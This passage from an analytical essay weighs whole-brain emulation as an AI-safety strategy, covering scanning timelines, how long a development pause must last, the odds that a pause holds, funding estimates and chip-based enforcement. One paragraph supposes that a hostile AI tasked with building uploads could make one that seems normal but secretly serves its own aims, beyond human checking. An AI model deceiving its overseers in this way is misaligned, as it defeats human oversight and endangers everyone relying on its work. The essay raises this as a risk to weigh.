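The stages mostly have to happen in sequence, and their times add up to 7 to 20 months, although the author estimates about 6 months at best and says it could easily take over a year. The fast versions need enormous preparation. A one-year human scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000, far more than anyone has.

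These estimates also allow too little time for testing. A few weeks with an emulated mouse can't show whether an emulated person would remain sane and kind for years. A cautious team would want to watch the emulation for much longer, and perhaps emulate monkeys first.

The help comes too late if AGI becomes superintelligence within a few months, but might come just in time if that takes several years. Funding emulation beforehand would do little to change this if, as the memo predicts, AGI could quickly redo most of what people had learned. That reasoning is less convincing for physical work that AGI couldn't redo quickly, such as building microscopes or preserving tissue.

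People would also have to trust a very capable AI to discover how brains learn and to rebuild somebody's mind, because they could not check most of its work. An AI with hostile aims could make an upload that seemed normal but served those aims. If people had good reason to trust the AI with this job, they would already have a powerful AI that did what they wanted without being an upload, and the claim that survival depends on partly human AI would look doubtful. Simple tools such as tracing software don't raise this problem, but they save much less time.

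### How long a pause would have to last

Holding back other AI would give emulation more time. The length of the pause depends on three things:

pause needed = date of uploads − date of superintelligence + time for the uploads to do something useful

The table allows four years for that last part. It uses the AGI forecasts as dates for superintelligence and assumes that emulation gets no special help from AI.

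| Superintelligence without a pause | Uploads in 2048 | Uploads in 2068 | Uploads in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 20 years | 40 years | 70 years |
| 2050 | 2 years | 22 years | 52 years |

A pause that began after AGI but before superintelligence could be much shorter, because AGI could do the research. Given the memo's 7 to 20 months and the same four years of work, it would need to last about four and a half to six years. But throughout that time, many people would have access to AI almost capable of producing a superintelligence, and any of them could break the agreement. A pause that began earlier would have to last longer but might be easier to keep, since fewer people would be close to building a superintelligence.

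Nobody can know in advance how long a pause will hold. If it is equally likely to collapse in any month, then:

chance that it lasts long enough = e<sup>−time needed ÷ average length</sup>

A type of pause that lasts five years on average has only a 37% chance of lasting five years. To be 80% sure of getting five years, the world would need a type of pause that lasts more than 22 years on average. To be 80% sure of getting 20 years, it would need one that lasts about 90 years on average.

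The memo uses the same kind of reasoning to judge whether emulation is worth funding now. It assumes a 10% chance that uploads would be useful at all, a 10% chance that politics would allow a pause, and a 0.3% chance that spending $100 million would save enough time to finish uploads before the pause collapsed. If uploads then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the spending would reduce the overall risk by about 3 in a million.

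All four numbers are guesses. Someone who accepts the necessity claim would be certain that uploads are useful and might put the benefit at 59 points, as in the first example. With the other two numbers unchanged, the same money would reduce the risk by nearly 2 in 10,000, about 59 times as much as before. Disagreement about funding emulation therefore comes less from people's views about biology than from how dangerous they think other AI would be.

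A pause could also hinder uploads. Governments would probably enforce it by restricting large collections of chips, as Buterin's proposal for a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware would do. One upload might need 40,000 chips, and from outside it would look much like the AI projects the pause was meant to stop. Inspectors would have to let uploads run while making sure nobody used the same machines to train other AI systems.
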